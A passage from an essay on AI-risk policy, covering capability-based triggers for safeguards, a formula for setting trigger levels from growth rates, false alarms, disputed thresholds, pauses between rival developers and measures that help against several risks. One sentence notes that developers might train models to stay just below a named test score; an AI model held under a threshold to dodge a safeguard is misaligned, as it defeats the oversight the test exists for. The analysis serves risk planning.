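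Under his assumptions, a single pass lowers the average estimated risk from 50 to about 20 per cent, and a single failure raises it to about 80 per cent. But the tests do not distinguish well between moderate risks. If the risk stayed constant, a system with a 10 per cent risk would pass three tests in a row 73 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk 51 per cent of the time.

Capability triggers can also work for the risks that AI affects. In 2025, AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, years before most biology experts had expected. If a government had tied mandatory screening of DNA orders to that test result, it could have acted at once, five years sooner than if it had scheduled screening for 2030. Similarly, nuclear powers could open extra lines of communication in response to an apparent AI breakthrough.

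Fixed dates are still useful because factories, budgets and training programmes need schedules, and companies can't dispute whether a date has arrived. But if a date passes without incident, people may dismiss whoever warned about it. Ord expects some such dismissals in 2027, because many readers took *AI 2027* as a precise prediction.

### How triggers fail

A trigger has to go off early enough for people to respond. If a safeguard takes time *L* to build and the measured capability doubles every *D*, the trigger should be at

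dangerous level / 2^(*L*/*D*)

If a safeguard takes a year, the trigger for starting it is about a quarter of the dangerous level at METR's slowest doubling time of 196 days, and about a seventeenth at its fastest, 89 days. Planners therefore need a rough growth rate even when they have no date. They also need a measurement that is reliable across the relevant range, and METR's time horizons became unreliable above 16 hours.

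Setting the trigger very low causes false alarms. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

When a threshold is vague, people can dispute whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress has this problem because someone must judge how much of the speed-up AI caused. Naming the test, the score and an outside judge beforehand would leave less to dispute, although developers might then train their models to stay just below that score.

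Competitors may also keep developing their systems during a pause. Bostrom thinks a leading developer can usefully spend its lead on safety until a rival catches up, but that current leads last only a few months. Suppose a year's pause would cut the leader's risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent, while a less careful rival's system carries a risk of 20 per cent. The pause would lower the total risk only if the rival had less than a one in three chance of launching first.

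An agreement that covers both developers avoids this problem. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. Such a pause would be hard to arrange after a trigger had occurred, so governments would need to negotiate the terms and inspection methods beforehand.

### Measures that help against several risks

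Some measures are worth taking whichever risk comes first. Food that people can produce without much sunlight would help after a nuclear winter or a large volcanic eruption. Screening DNA orders makes it harder to cause an engineered pandemic, whether or not AI is involved. Better relations between great powers reduce the risk of war and make it easier to agree on AI safety. McAleese calls such actions "robustly positive", meaning they are very likely to help across a wide range of scenarios.

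Other measures may reduce one risk but increase another. Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could do this. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, and a ban in one country could move it to a less careful one. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when it ends. Strict worldwide enforcement might prevent these problems but could help create a totalitarian state. These risks don't rule out a pause, but they make its scope and the conditions for ending it as important as its length.

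Even safety research may not always lower the total risk. McAleese considers it robustly positive, but Binder notes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than is best for humanity. Suppose a developer will launch as soon as the risk falls to 20 per cent. A new safety technique might bring the launch forward without making it safer. The technique would do more good if regulators also stopped developers from launching at that level of risk.
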